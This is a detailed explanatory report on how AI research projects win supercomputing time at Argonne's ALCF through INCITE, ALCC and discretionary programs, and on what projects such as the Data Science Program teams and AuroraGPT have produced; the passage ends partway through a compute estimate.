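# How AI projects get computing time at the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, and what they have done with it

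## How does an AI project get time on Argonne's machines?

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) is a supercomputing center at Argonne National Laboratory, outside Chicago. The US Department of Energy (DOE) funds it and opens it to outside researchers, who compete for time on its machines. A sister center in Tennessee, the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), runs a comparable machine called Frontier. The two centers jointly run their largest competition for computing time. Teams that train neural networks apply under mostly the same rules as teams that simulate supernovae or jet engines.

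Intel and HPE built ALCF's main machine, Aurora, which opened to all approved users in January 2025. It is an exascale computer, meaning it can do at least a billion billion calculations per second. It has 10,624 nodes, or servers, each with six graphics processors (GPUs) and two ordinary processors, for a total of 63,744 GPUs (Allen, Anchell and colleagues, 2025, *Aurora*). Polaris, the smaller machine, has four NVIDIA GPUs per node and a speed of 44 petaflops, a few percent of Aurora's.

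The facility awards time in node-hours. A node-hour is the use of one node for one hour. Aurora has 10,624 nodes, which supply about 255,000 node-hours a day. An award of 1,000,000 node-hours equals a little under four days of the whole machine, or six million GPU-hours, though a project would normally spread it over many smaller jobs. Hours on one machine do not transfer to another.

### How the time divides

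Three programs award most of the computing time on Aurora. ALCF and OLCF jointly run the largest, INCITE (Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment). DOE runs the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), named after its Advanced Scientific Computing Research program. ALCF makes the smaller Director's Discretionary awards on its own authority. The table draws on INCITE's call for 2027 and the DOE Office of Science's *Call for Proposals* for 2026–27. The award sizes for ALCC and Director's Discretionary are estimates that Riley, then ALCF's director of science, gave in *Allocation Programs at the ALCF* (2023), before Aurora opened.

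| | INCITE | ALCC | Director's Discretionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time | up to 60% | 10–30% | about 10% |
| Who decides | managers of ALCF and OLCF | DOE program managers | ALCF management |
| Expected Aurora award, in node-hours | 500,000–2 million | 250,000–1 million | 50,000–250,000 |
| Length | 1–3 years | 1 year, up to 3 with renewal | 3–6 months, renewable |
| When to apply | April to June | November to January | any time |

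Published figures for the split vary. *2027 INCITE Proposal Writing Webinar* (Berrill, Bykov and Ghadar, 2026) gave applicants the usual one, 60/30/10, in April. ALCF has shown 60/20/20 in some years, Riley put ALCC at 30 percent on one slide and 20 to 30 percent on another, and DOE's call offers 10 to 30 percent of each machine. Most likely, these are ceilings, and DOE decides how much of its 30 percent to use and leaves the rest to the facility's director. If ALCC took 20 percent, the director would also have 20 percent.

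Actual shares can be further off than that. For Aurora's first year, *Aurora Experiences and ALCF Update* (Martin, 2025) lists 22.6 million node-hours for INCITE, 5 million for ALCC and 19.8 million for the Early Science Program, which prepares software for a new machine and is part of the director's share. INCITE thus had 48 percent of the combined total and ALCC about 11 percent.

INCITE awarded 29.3 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026. If that is 60 percent of the time ALCF can allocate on the machine, the total is about 49 million node-hours a year, a little over half of what the nodes would supply running nonstop. Maintenance, failures and gaps between jobs presumably take up much of the rest.

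### An INCITE proposal from call to award

Researchers at universities, companies and government laboratories anywhere in the world may apply to INCITE. They don't need DOE funding or a topic that serves DOE's mission. The award covers only computing time and data storage, so applicants must show that they already have funding for salaries and everything else, or they are ineligible. Berrill and colleagues told applicants that an average award is equivalent to several million dollars.

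INCITE's call for 2027 opened on April 8, 2026 and closed on June 15. Under its *New Proposal Preparation Instructions for Authors*, a team writes up to 15 pages on the significance of the work, its objectives and its technical approach, and adds a table that ties each milestone to a number of node-hours. The team must also show that it needs a machine of this class, which usually means using around 20 percent or more of its processors, memory, network or disk. For Aurora's processors, 20 percent is about 2,100 nodes, or 12,700 GPUs.

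A single training run at that scale easily passes that test, but a search over thousands of small models may not. INCITE accepts large collections of separate jobs only if together they would take unacceptably long on a less powerful machine, and it does not count small jobs that a team has bundled just to reach the threshold.

Applicants must also show either strong scaling (the same problem finishes faster on more nodes) or weak scaling (the problem grows in proportion to the number of nodes). Training a neural network on more nodes often means using more examples per training step, and past some point the extra examples do little to improve the model. INCITE therefore asks AI teams that rely on weak scaling to justify the scientific benefit of running at large scale and to address any trouble with hyperparameters, the settings that govern training. When judging readiness, reviewers take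 into account that AI applications have only a short history on machines of this size.

According to Berrill and colleagues, projects cannot put certain kinds of data on the machines, including personally identifiable information, classified material, and information about developing weapons of mass destruction. This rules out training on identifiable patient records, for example.

Review takes about four months. Panels of outside scientists, each covering a discipline, judge scientific merit and likely impact, which count most. According to INCITE's policy document (2024), one primary and two secondary reviewers assess each proposal, and the panel then meets to discuss, rate and rank the submissions. A separate Data and AI panel may also read a proposal, so both biologists and machine-learning specialists might review a protein-design model. The 2026 round had 109 reviewers.

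Meanwhile, computing experts, mostly from the two facilities, assess technical readiness. They check whether the code runs efficiently at the proposed scale and whether the request is reasonable, and they can send questions back to the applicant. A good technical report is not enough to win an award. If the report is poor, INCITE may suggest that the team get a Director's Discretionary award first and then reapply, which can delay an otherwise strong project.

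An awards committee decides which projects get time. Its members are the directors of the two facilities, their directors of science, the INCITE manager and other senior managers. They start with the panels' rankings and then decide how much time each project gets, cutting requests where demand exceeds supply. DOE must approve every award. Applicants receive the reviewers' reports without the ratings or rankings, and an appeal can succeed only if someone made a procedural or clerical error. Projects with multi-year awards go through a lighter review each year, and INCITE has turned some down for changing scope or falling behind.

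Since 2022 the committee has set aside 10 percent of the time for an early-career track, open to researchers within ten years of their doctorate who have never led an INCITE project. Their proposals go through the same reviews as the others, but the committee considers them separately. It is hard to tell how much this helps. According to Berrill and colleagues' figures, 13 of 37 early-career applicants (35 percent) won time for 2026, compared with 46 percent of all new proposals. Early-career applicants might have done worse without the track, though, and the winners received 16 percent of the time, well above the 10 percent reserved.

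### How many proposals succeed

INCITE (2025) announced 75 awards for 2026, chosen from 143 proposals that requested more than 141 million node-hours in total on Aurora, Frontier and Polaris. In April, Berrill and colleagues also reported 75 awards, but from 142 proposals, and counted 13 early-career awards where the announcement had 14. The INCITE (2026) fact sheets list 77 projects, but 75 is probably the better figure because the other two sources agree on it. Thirty-seven of the 75 projects received time on Aurora, with a median award of 780,000 node-hours, or about three days of the whole machine.

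The program has grown since the exascale machines arrived. Riley counted 53 awards for 2022 and 56 for 2023. HPCwire's *INCITE Program Awards Supercomputing Time to 75 High-Impact Projects* (2023) reported 75 awards from 108 proposals for 2024, and Argonne National Laboratory reported 81 awards for 2025. These totals cover both facilities and all fields, not just AI.

The odds are also better than they used to be. INCITE's policy document gives the historical success rate for new proposals as a quarter to a third, well below the 46 percent of 2026. Riley's curve of acceptance over a machine's life starts high, to encourage adoption, and is lowest near the end, when competition peaks. The 2026 requests fit that curve, with applicants requesting about 1.8 times the available time on Aurora and 2.8 times the available time on the older Polaris. If the pattern holds, time on Aurora will get harder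 to win as the machine ages. INCITE has since dropped Polaris, leaving Aurora and Frontier for 2027.

INCITE planned to notify applicants for 2027 in November 2026, with awards to begin on February 1. No totals for that round could be found as of early December, but public notices can lag, so the decisions may still be on time. For example, OLCF (2026) has the previous round's announcement dated April, almost five months after INCITE first issued it.

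### ALCC and Director's Discretionary

ALCC is open to the same range of institutions as INCITE and does not require DOE sponsorship either. But DOE favors risky projects with large potential benefits that bear directly on its mission, respond to a national emergency or bring new people into large-scale computing. An AI project with no link to energy or DOE's sciences therefore has a weaker case here than at INCITE, which accepts projects on any subject. DOE program managers and outside experts review the proposals, and a working group of DOE managers makes the selection.

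For the year starting in July 2026, DOE offered an estimated 16 million node-hours on Aurora and 1 million on Polaris. Requests that exceed a set maximum or don't use the GPUs may go unread, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Proposal Submission Information*. The Department of Energy (2025) announced that it had awarded more than 38 million node-hours to 56 projects across its computing centers in the previous year's round. ALCF hosted 25 of those projects. The largest ALCF award in that round was 2 million node-hours for particle physics, twice the top of Riley's estimated range.

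DOE changed three rules for 2026–27. Applicants now submit a single full proposal, with no pre-proposal. They can request up to three years of computing time, but must still file a renewal for each year after the first. On November 1, 2026 and March 1, 2027, DOE will take back a percentage of unused hours and give them to other projects. This last change could hurt AI teams in particular, because a team that spends the autumn preparing data for one long training run in the spring would have most of its hours unused on both dates.

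Newcomers usually start with a Director's Discretionary award. Any researcher at a university, company or other research institution can send ALCF a short application at any time. ALCF staff check that the project needs a supercomputer and is feasible, and Riley put the turnaround at about two weeks. Riley's slides give inconsistent award sizes. One lists the low tens of thousands of node-hours, and another lists the larger Aurora range in the table above.

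Most of these awards are meant to help teams prepare INCITE or ALCC proposals. A team moves its software to Aurora, measures how it scales and includes the measurements in its proposal. INCITE does not strictly require data from the machine itself, but it strongly encourages applicants to get some and advises them to request discretionary time at least two months before its call closes. ALCF has also used the director's share for its own programs, including the ALCF Data Science Program for data-heavy and machine-learning work. It now lists a separate route for AI projects, APEX, which provides help from staff and postdocs as well as computing time.

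### Access without a large award

Researchers use the ALCF AI Testbed to find out whether a model runs better on chips designed specifically for neural networks than on GPUs. They apply for time through Director's Discretionary. The testbed's machines come from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, and are much smaller than Aurora. Martin described the SambaNova system as eight nodes with 64 accelerators in all, and the Groq system as nine nodes of eight chips each.

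Projects can also get time on the Testbed through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot, a program led by the National Science Foundation that gives US researchers and educators access to computing, data and models. Three of the 35 projects in its first round went to the Testbed, according to ALCF's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*. Wenqian Dong of Florida International University planned AI surrogates, models that replace the slowest parts of a simulation. Ravi Madduri of Argonne planned to compare methods of federated learning, in which several institutions train a model together without sharing their data. Lijing Wang of the University of Connecticut proposed to simulate water on 2,000 mountain slopes and train a fast forecasting model on the output. The announcement describes only plans, and no results from the three projects were found.

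Researchers who only need answers from an existing model can instead use the inference service that Argonne announced in May 2026. Inference means running a trained model. *Argonne Unveils AI Inference Service for Research Community* (Jamison, 2026) reports that users can query Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, as well as vision models, models for particular sciences and Argonne's own AuroraGPT. The service runs on two smaller ALCF systems, Sophia and Metis, and Argonne plans to extend it to two NVIDIA-based systems, Tara and Minerva. Users log in with credentials from their home institutions. The uses Jamison lists include predicting disruptions in fusion plasmas, filtering collider data and running ChemGraph, a system of AI agents that automates molecular simulations. Jamison names only national laboratories as user institutions, so it is unclear how easily a university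 group or a company can get access.

### Terms for companies

Companies compete on the same footing as universities, but INCITE also asks them to summarize the economic or strategic value of the work to the business. ALCF's *2025 Award List* includes INCITE projects led by principal investigators at JPMorgan Chase, GE Aerospace Research, Qubit Pharmaceuticals and Type One Energy.

Martin described two arrangements for companies. A company that does open research gets its time free and publishes significant results. One that wants to keep its results private signs a proprietary user agreement and pays the full cost of the time. A project can use proprietary software or input data and still count as open, as long as the company does not designate the output as proprietary. Proprietary projects go through the same peer review as open ones. INCITE bars proprietary information from proposals,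 so companies cannot use trade secrets to persuade the reviewers.

INCITE expects open projects to publish in open, peer-reviewed literature and to acknowledge the program and the facility. Berrill and colleagues also list quarterly progress reports, notice of significant accomplishments and an annual survey among a project leader's duties. They do not list releasing code, training data or the weights of a trained model.

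## Which AI projects got staff support as well as computing time, and what came of them?

Computing time is of limited use to a team whose software runs badly on the machine, so ALCF has run three programs that also provide staff help and, in many cases, a postdoctoral researcher. The ALCF Data Science Program (ADSP) started in 2016, the Aurora Early Science Program in 2017 and APEX (AI Program for EXploration) in 2026. ALCF hoped that teams in all three would go on to win time from INCITE or ALCC.

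| | ADSP | Aurora Early Science Program | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | data-heavy and machine-learning projects | software for a machine not yet built | new uses of AI in science |
| Main machines | Theta, later Polaris | test hardware, then Aurora | Aurora and Polaris |
| Length | two years, reviewed after one | open-ended; about six years of preparation | two years, reviewed after one |
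| Postdoc | for some teams | for every team | for some teams |

### The Data Science Program

ALCF started ADSP to develop data mining, machine learning and similar methods on supercomputers that researchers had mostly used for simulation. The first four teams got early access to Theta, an 8.5-petaflop machine with less than a hundredth of Aurora's speed. ALCF sorted the teams into two tiers, and only the two upper-tier teams, led by Jacqueline Cole and Doga Gursoy, had support from postdocs.

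ALCF's announcements for five terms name 18 projects:

| Term | New projects |
|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Jacqueline Cole (Cambridge), dyes for solar-powered windows; Doga Gursoy (Argonne), brain mapping; Fabien Delalondre (EPFL, Lausanne), brain simulation; Taylor Childers (Argonne), particle-collider data |
| 2017–18 | Rathakrishnan Bhaskaran (GE Global Research), turbulence models; Katrin Heitmann (Argonne), synthetic sky maps; Pierre Baldi (UC Irvine), searches for better neural-network settings; Alexandre Tkatchenko (Luxembourg), molecular crystals |
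| 2018–19 | Eliu Huerta (Illinois), gravitational-wave searches; Chris Jacobsen (Argonne and Northwestern), X-ray microscopy; Efthimios Kaxiras (Harvard), magnetic materials; Jin Wang (Argonne), ultrafast X-ray imaging |
| 2019–20 | Marco Govoni (Argonne), how materials respond to light; Robert Hovden (Michigan), 3D imaging; Andrzej Szelc (Manchester), neutrino detectors |
| 2021–22 | Logan Ward (Argonne), molecules for batteries; Marco Del Tutto (Fermilab), neutrino data; George Stein (Lawrence Berkeley), galaxy images |

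The program moved toward AI over time. In the first round, only Cole's project description mentioned machine learning. Two years later, ALCF said all four new projects would use AI methods. By 2021 the teams were planning to link several neural networks or use them to direct other work. Ward, for example, wanted software that would choose and run its own simulations to search tens of millions of candidate battery molecules. Del Tutto hoped to use Polaris to cut the time needed to reprocess neutrino data from months or years to hours.

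Early results were uneven, judging by ALCF's *Argonne’s data science program adds new projects, doubles in size*. After a year, Gursoy's team had streamlined the reconstruction of mouse brains from images that show individual cells and blood vessels. Childers's team had the main software of ATLAS, one of the large experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, running on Theta. Delalondre's team was still writing code and setting up its infrastructure.

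### From window dyes to language models

Cole, a materials physicist at the University of Cambridge, has the best-documented results of the ADSP leaders. Her 2016 project looked for better dyes for windows that generate electricity from sunlight. The team planned to gather the properties of known molecules from published papers, use machine learning and simulation to pick promising ones, and test those in experiments. In the first year, the team mined 300,000 articles and built a large database of candidates. ALCF renewed the project twice, giving it three years in a program whose awards normally lasted two.

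The text mining eventually led to language models. Argonne National Laboratory's *Turning materials data into AI-powered lab assistants* traces Cole's work at ALCF back to the ADSP award and describes a three-step method. First, a program called ChemDataExtractor extracts materials and their measured properties from journal articles into a database. The team's algorithms then turn the database into questions and answers. Finally, the team fine-tunes a small existing language model on these questions and answers, which is much less expensive than training a model from scratch.

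The team produced hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pairs about solar cells. Models fine-tuned on them were up to 20 percent more accurate on questions about solar cells than models trained on general data, according to ALCF's *AI Tools for Data-Driven Molecular Engineering*. The team also built a database of more than 720,000 records on how materials deform under stress, and used it to train MechBERT. (BERT is a small language model that Google released in 2018.) The team generated nearly 100,000 more pairs about thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. A small model trained on a mixture of these and general questions did better than one trained on either set alone.

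A fourth study did include some pretraining, which meant training an existing model on more text from one field, optoelectronics, before training it for any task. Optoelectronics covers devices such as light sensors and displays. The team cut the computing needed for this step by more than 80 percent with no loss of accuracy.

It is hard to tell how good these models are by current standards. "Up to 20 percent" is a best case, and could mean either percentage points or a relative gain. Argonne National Laboratory also reports that the small models matched or beat much larger ones, but does not name the larger ones. The modest hardware needed for fine-tuning seems a firmer advantage. Cole says that once someone has done the hard work of building the dataset, other researchers could fine-tune a model for their own field on a few GPUs or even a personal computer.

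The language models grew indirectly out of the ADSP award, which was for finding dyes. The award's last recorded renewal was for 2018–19, and the papers on language models date from 2025. Cole kept using ALCF's machines in between, but neither account names the program that provided the later computing time.

### Three-dimensional images in real time

ALCF interpreted "data science" broadly enough to include Robert Hovden's tomography project at the University of Michigan. Tomography combines many images of an object into a three-dimensional picture. A technique called compressed sensing gives sharper pictures by assuming that the image has a simple underlying structure, but it takes a lot of computing and is sensitive to its settings, so researchers usually had to finish an experiment before they could see the result.

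When ALCF renewed the project for 2021–22, it reported that the team had spent the first year building software that reconstructs the image while the microscope is still collecting data. ALCF gave no figures for speed or image quality. For the second year, Hovden planned to demonstrate the method on commercial electron microscopes and at Argonne's X-ray source, and to add it to an open-source imaging package. Compressed sensing does not require a neural network, so this is an AI project only in a loose sense.

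### How ADSP ended

ALCF has since closed ADSP, saying the program had been "instrumental" in preparing researchers to use machine learning on traditional supercomputers. It gives no date, but it must have closed the program after the 2021 awards. The explanation makes some sense, since AI teams now compete for INCITE time directly. ALCF did not merge ADSP into another program at the time, and it now refers newcomers to Director's Discretionary awards. APEX closely resembles ADSP, but ALCF does not describe it as a successor in its call for APEX proposals.

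### Early Science on Aurora

ALCF chose ten simulation projects for Aurora's Early Science Program in 2017. A year later ALCF added ten projects in data science and machine learning, and assigned a postdoc to every team:

| Leader and institution | Aim |
|---|---|
| David Bross, Argonne | Predict chemical reactions in gases and on catalysts |
| William Detmold, MIT | Work out how dark matter particles might interact with atomic nuclei |
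| Nicola Ferrier, Argonne | Map neurons and their connections, eventually in a cubic centimeter of brain |
| Salman Habib, Argonne | Connect simulations of the universe with a large telescope survey |
| Ken Jansen, University of Colorado Boulder | Improve turbulence models and use them to design airflow control for an aircraft's tail |
| Noa Marom, Carnegie Mellon | Find organic materials that would let solar cells produce more electricity |
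| James Proudfoot, Argonne | Prepare the ATLAS experiment's data analysis for Aurora |
| Amanda Randles, Duke and Oak Ridge | Model how tumor cells travel through the bloodstream |
| Rick Stevens, Argonne | Predict how tumors respond to billions of virtual drugs |
| William Tang, Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory | Predict disruptions, sudden breakdowns of the plasma in a fusion reactor |

ALCF's *Early Science Program* now lists only nine simulation projects. That fits the total of 19 that Allen and colleagues report, so one of the original 20 projects apparently dropped out.

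### What Aurora's delays did to the teams

ALCF originally planned to install Aurora in 2018. *ALCF Data Science Program*, an abstract for an American Physical Society meeting, describes the planned machine as a 200-petaflop system that ADSP teams would move onto. DOE and Intel then redesigned Aurora as an exascale computer due in 2021. Scientific teams first got access in late 2023, and the machine opened fully in January 2025.

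The Early Science teams therefore spent about six years working with unfinished versions of Intel's software on test hardware that predated Aurora's GPUs. Allen and colleagues credit the teams with helping to debug that software. A joint center run by Argonne and Intel held 30 training events for them, and a working group met every two weeks to track how fast their programs ran. The machine-learning teams probably had an easier time than the simulation teams. Most AI researchers use PyTorch or TensorFlow, which Intel adapted to its GPUs, while many simulation teams had to rework their own code.

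The delay mainly deprived Early Science teams of their head start. They normally run their research on a machine before other users arrive, but on Aurora they started at the same time as the first INCITE and ALCC projects. ALCF still gave them more time than INCITE projects. Martin's figures for the first year come to about 1 million node-hours per Early Science project, compared with about 660,000 per INCITE project.

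The teams probably also lost some continuity because of the delay. Walter Hopkins has replaced Proudfoot as leader of the ATLAS project, and Allen and colleagues thank 11 former postdocs of the program who did not co-author the paper. Some of the AI plans may also have become outdated. Tang's 2018 proposal relied on convolutional and recurrent networks, which were standard designs then. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, have since partly replaced them.

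### What the Early Science teams produced

The program aimed to get its projects ready, and reviewers judged them by the technical standards that INCITE applies to proposals. Of the 19 projects, 16 passed. In the fall of 2024, all 16 ran on at least 2,000 of Aurora's nodes, about a fifth of the machine. Allen and colleagues do not give separate results for the machine-learning projects.

Aiichiro Nakano's group at the University of Southern California, which studies how light changes materials, has one of the clearest performance results, although ALCF chose its work as a simulation project. One part of the group's software simulates the light and the electrons directly. Another uses a neural network in place of computationally demanding quantum calculations, so that the group can follow far more atoms for far longer. Both parts ran on 60,000 of Aurora's GPUs with almost no loss of efficiency,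 according to INCITE. The direct simulation reached 1.87 exaflops, well above the 1.01 exaflops that Aurora recorded on the standard benchmark for supercomputers, probably because the group's software uses less precise arithmetic. The 1.87 exaflops figure does not measure the neural network's speed or accuracy.

Tang's work on fusion continues in a project led by Xishuo Wei of the University of California, Irvine. The team wants to predict and control fast-moving particles in a fusion plasma in real time. It combines FRNN, Tang's deep-learning software, with GTC, a program that simulates the plasma from basic physics. INCITE reports that the team has finished large simulations of plasma waves in DIII-D, an experimental fusion device in San Diego, and published a paper in *Physical Review Letters*. The team has also made progress training SGTC, a neural network that imitates GTC. Simulations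 based on thousands of DIII-D experiments were still to come. INCITE's summary does not include how often FRNN predicts a disruption correctly or how much warning it gives, which would be the most useful measure of progress toward Tang's original aim.

Marom's group has developed a way to search for organic semiconductors, carbon-based materials used in solar cells and displays. Their usefulness depends on how their electrons behave after absorbing light. Calculating this for one crystal can involve hundreds of atoms, so the group cannot do it for the million materials it would like to screen. Instead, it uses a machine-learning model to pick a few crystals for the full calculation, retrains the model on the results, and repeats the process. This should need far fewer calculations than choosing crystals at random, but INCITE's summary does not include the number of good materials the search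 has found.

In *Director's Letter*, part of the facility's report on 2024, ALCF director Papka also named software from two other projects among the exciting work on Aurora: Randles's blood-flow program HARVEY and Jansen's fluid-dynamics program PHASTA, which now includes machine learning. The letter gives no measurements for either.

### Did the program lead to larger awards?

At least three of the ten data and learning leaders have their own INCITE awards for 2026, and a fourth is part of another team:

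| Early Science leader | Role in 2026 INCITE project | Subject | Aurora node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stevens | leader | AuroraGPT, a language model for science | 3,000,000 |
| Marom | leader | organic semiconductors | 1,000,000 |
| Tang | co-investigator under Wei | fusion plasmas | 1,000,000 |
| Randles | leader | blood cells in a microfluidic device | 200,000 |

Together these projects hold 5.2 million node-hours, or 18 percent of the Aurora time INCITE awarded for the year. Nakano leads another project with 1 million node-hours. Azton Wells, one of the Early Science Program's postdocs, now also leads a project, with 400,000 node-hours to build a language model for genomes.

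By Allen and colleagues' count, 15 of the 34 INCITE projects and 3 of the 13 ALCC projects on Aurora in its first year already involved people or software from the Early Science Program. This count is generous, because it includes projects that merely use a program that an Early Science team helped to adapt.

These numbers are consistent with the program working, but they are weak evidence that it caused the later awards. ALCF picked the teams in a competition, so they were probably already stronger than average, and there is no comparison group of similar teams that applied and lost. Some teams also won time on a machine the program did not prepare them for. INCITE gave Randles more than twice as much time on Oak Ridge's Frontier as on Aurora, and gave Wei and Tang equal amounts on both.

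The later awards also differ in how closely they follow the Early Science projects. Marom's best shows the program working as ALCF intended, since it continues the same research with the same mix of quantum calculations and machine learning. Tang's is similar, though under a new leader. Stevens moved from predicting drug responses to building a general language model, so the Early Science project may have contributed little beyond experience with the machine. Randles's new project is still about cells in blood, but its summary does not mention machine learning.

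### APEX

ALCF opened its call for APEX proposals in January 2026, according to insideHPC's *ALCF Issues AI for Science Program Call for Proposals, Feb. 27 Deadline* (2026). Applicants had until February 27. ALCF planned to notify the winners on March 27, hold a three-day hackathon at Argonne at the end of April and start the projects on May 1. The projects run for two years, with a review after the first.

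The program is for teams that apply AI in a new way or bring an established method into a new field. ALCF's examples include AI systems that steer experiments and fast models that stand in for slow simulations. A proposal could be at most five pages long, a third of INCITE's limit, and had to explain how the work could lead to a strong INCITE or ALCC proposal.

APEX awards are small. ALCF's *APEX Proposal Requirements and Submissions Instructions* limits them to 250,000 node-hours a year on Aurora, about one day of the whole machine, and 25,000 on Polaris. The Aurora limit is the top of Riley's range for Director's Discretionary awards and half the bottom of the range for INCITE. A team could test its methods with that much time, but would probably need a larger award to train a very large model.

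Staff support is a large part of what ALCF's *AI Program for EXploration (APEX)* offers. ALCF promises each team a staff collaborator and a postdoc whom ALCF hires and pays. But according to the more detailed instructions, which are more likely to be accurate, only some teams will get a postdoc. Teams can also use ALCF's specialized AI chips and inference services, and ALCF is willing to host a team's own model so that programs running on Aurora or Polaris can query it.

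In return, teams must give ALCF staff meaningful access to their data and software, which could deter companies and anyone working with confidential data. Like INCITE applicants, they must have their own funding. They must also send a progress report every quarter, and ALCF removes teams that don't.

Web searches turned up no list of the projects ALCF chose, so it is unclear how many there are. Any results would be early, since the projects were due to start only seven months ago. INCITE's call for 2027 closed six weeks after that start date, too soon for most new teams to have much to show. Their first realistic chance at a larger award is probably the ALCC round that normally runs from November to January.

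## Which language-model teams received time, and what did they produce?

Since 2024, INCITE and ALCC have given at least seven teams time at Argonne to build language models or find better ways of training them, not counting models of genomes and proteins. The largest project is AuroraGPT, Argonne's own attempt to build a language model for science.

The table draws on INCITE's announcements and fact sheets, and on DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Factsheets 2025* (2025). It shows only hours on Argonne's machines, although most of the teams also have time on Frontier or Perlmutter, a DOE machine at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. "Plan only" means the award documents describe the team's plans but no results.

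| Award | Leader and institution | Aurora node-hours | Polaris node-hours | Aim | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE 2024 | Abhinav Bhatele, University of Maryland | 50,000 | 100,000 | Train new neural-network designs and release them openly | Plan only |
| INCITE 2025 | Rick Stevens, Argonne | 770,000 | 150,000 | AuroraGPT | Models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters |
| INCITE 2026 | Rick Stevens, Argonne | 3,000,000 | 75,000 | AuroraGPT, continued | Plan only |
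| INCITE 2026 | Silvia Crivelli, Lawrence Berkeley | 100,000 | none | Model of veterans' health records | Two earlier models, probably trained on Frontier |
| ALCC 2025–26 | Zheng Zhang, UC Santa Barbara | 600,000 | 100,000 | Make training cheaper | Plan only |
| ALCC 2025–26 | Kibaek Kim, Argonne | 307,200 | 102,400 | Train on data that institutions cannot share | Plan only |
| ALCC 2025–26 | Harshitha Menon, Lawrence Livermore | 200,000 | none | Write and speed up supercomputer code | Plan only |
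| ALCC 2025–26 | Emmanouil Koukoumidis, Oumi | none | 100,000 | Alignment of foundation models | Title only |

### AuroraGPT's plan and its models so far

Stevens leads AuroraGPT with Ian Foster, also of Argonne. The laboratory pays for it from its internal research budget, according to *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), a talk by the head of the project's inference group. Argonne National Laboratory's *INCITE program awards supercomputing time to 81 high-impact projects* lists the project's first INCITE award, for 2025. The Aurora portion of the award nearly quadrupled for 2026, to 3 million node-hours, or almost 12 days of the whole machine. That is about a tenth of the Aurora time INCITE awarded for the year and 50% more than the top of the range it tells applicants to expect. It is apparently the largest Aurora award in the round.

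The team plans to build models with 8 billion to 400 billion or more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It would train them on general text, code and scientific data, then fine-tune them to follow instructions and hold conversations. Thakur's slides include an intermediate step at 70 billion parameters.

The models documented so far are below that range. *AuroraGPT* (Foreman, 2025), a talk given in December 2025, presented a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion. It included no training run for a 70-billion- or 400-billion-parameter model. Foreman co-leads the project's training group, so the talk is probably a good guide to what existed at the time.

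These were also small jobs for Aurora. The team trained the 7-billion model on 64 nodes, less than 1 percent of the machine, and ran the 2-billion model on 256 and 520 nodes. These runs all used far fewer than the roughly 2,100 nodes that INCITE usually looks for, so the case for such a large award depends on the team's future models.

The team most likely based its 7-billion-parameter model on the design of Meta's Llama 3 without reusing Meta's trained parameters. ALCF's case study *AuroraGPT* describes the team as adapting Llama 3 for Aurora and then training it on 2 trillion tokens. But the team also changed the sizes of the model's inner layers to suit the hardware, which would make it hard to reuse Meta's parameters, and Foreman describes the project's models as trained entirely from scratch.

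The model may not have learned much science either. Thakur lists Dolma, a public collection of mostly general text, as a source of 2 trillion tokens, the same amount used to train the 7-billion-parameter model. If the team used only Dolma, the model does not yet test the project's main idea, which is to add about 100 million scientific papers, along with scientific data rewritten as text, and measure how much they help.

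Thakur's list of models on ALCF's inference service includes four versions of AuroraGPT. Their names suggest the team fine-tuned at least three of them to follow instructions or match people's preferences. Two names end in "0125" and one in "0225", probably for January and February 2025. If so, the team already had a base model when its first INCITE award began, and some of the training may have used computing time outside that award. When Thakur spoke in September 2025, only Argonne staff and ALCF users could query the service, but Argonne has since opened it to other institutions.

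### How good are the models?

Thakur, Foreman and ALCF give no benchmark scores for any AuroraGPT model. Foreman presents curves of the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The loss for the 2-billion-parameter model stayed stable through all 7 trillion tokens, which is an achievement on new hardware and software, but it doesn't show whether the model can answer questions about chemistry.

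The evaluation group has done more work on how to test models than on testing AuroraGPT, at least in public. Its method, EAIRA, combines multiple-choice questions, open-ended problems and two ways of studying how scientists actually use a model. Thakur describes three examples:

- For a test in astronomy, researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write five multiple-choice questions on each of 885 review articles, 4,425 in all. People checked 200 of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, and Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Thakur considered the test nearly saturated, meaning that it could no longer separate the best models.
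- SciCode has 80 research programming problems, which scientists divided into 338 smaller ones. A model must write working functions for the parts and combine them into a solution.
- On February 28, 2025, about 1,500 scientists at nine DOE laboratories tried OpenAI and Anthropic models on more than 2,800 problems from their own work. They assessed over 15,000 responses.

The last exercise may also help AuroraGPT directly, because the project is short of scientific conversations for fine-tuning. To test safety, the group planned to use existing benchmarks, including WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons. Thakur gives no AuroraGPT results for those either. The slides do compare fine-tuned models on reasoning, truthfulness, math and coding, but those models are versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

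The project's tools are easier to assess, and other teams could use them even if AuroraGPT turned out to be mediocre. Before training, the software must build an index of the text so that it can draw each batch from the right mix of sources. The team cut the time this takes for 2 trillion tokens from about an hour to two minutes by spreading the work over many processors. Another tool, AdaParse, estimates how hard each PDF is to read and picks a suitable program to extract its text. A third, LSHBloom, finds duplicate documents and, by Thakur's account, runs 270 percent faster than a standard method with no loss of accuracy.

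### How much computing would the plan take?

A common rule is that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Roughly two of these are for making the prediction, and the other four are for calculating how to adjust the parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 2 trillion tokens, that comes to 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion, or 8.4 × 10²² operations.

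If each of Aurora's GPUs sustains 100 teraflops, or 100 trillion operations per second, a node with six GPUs does about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At that rate, the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 39,000 node-hours.

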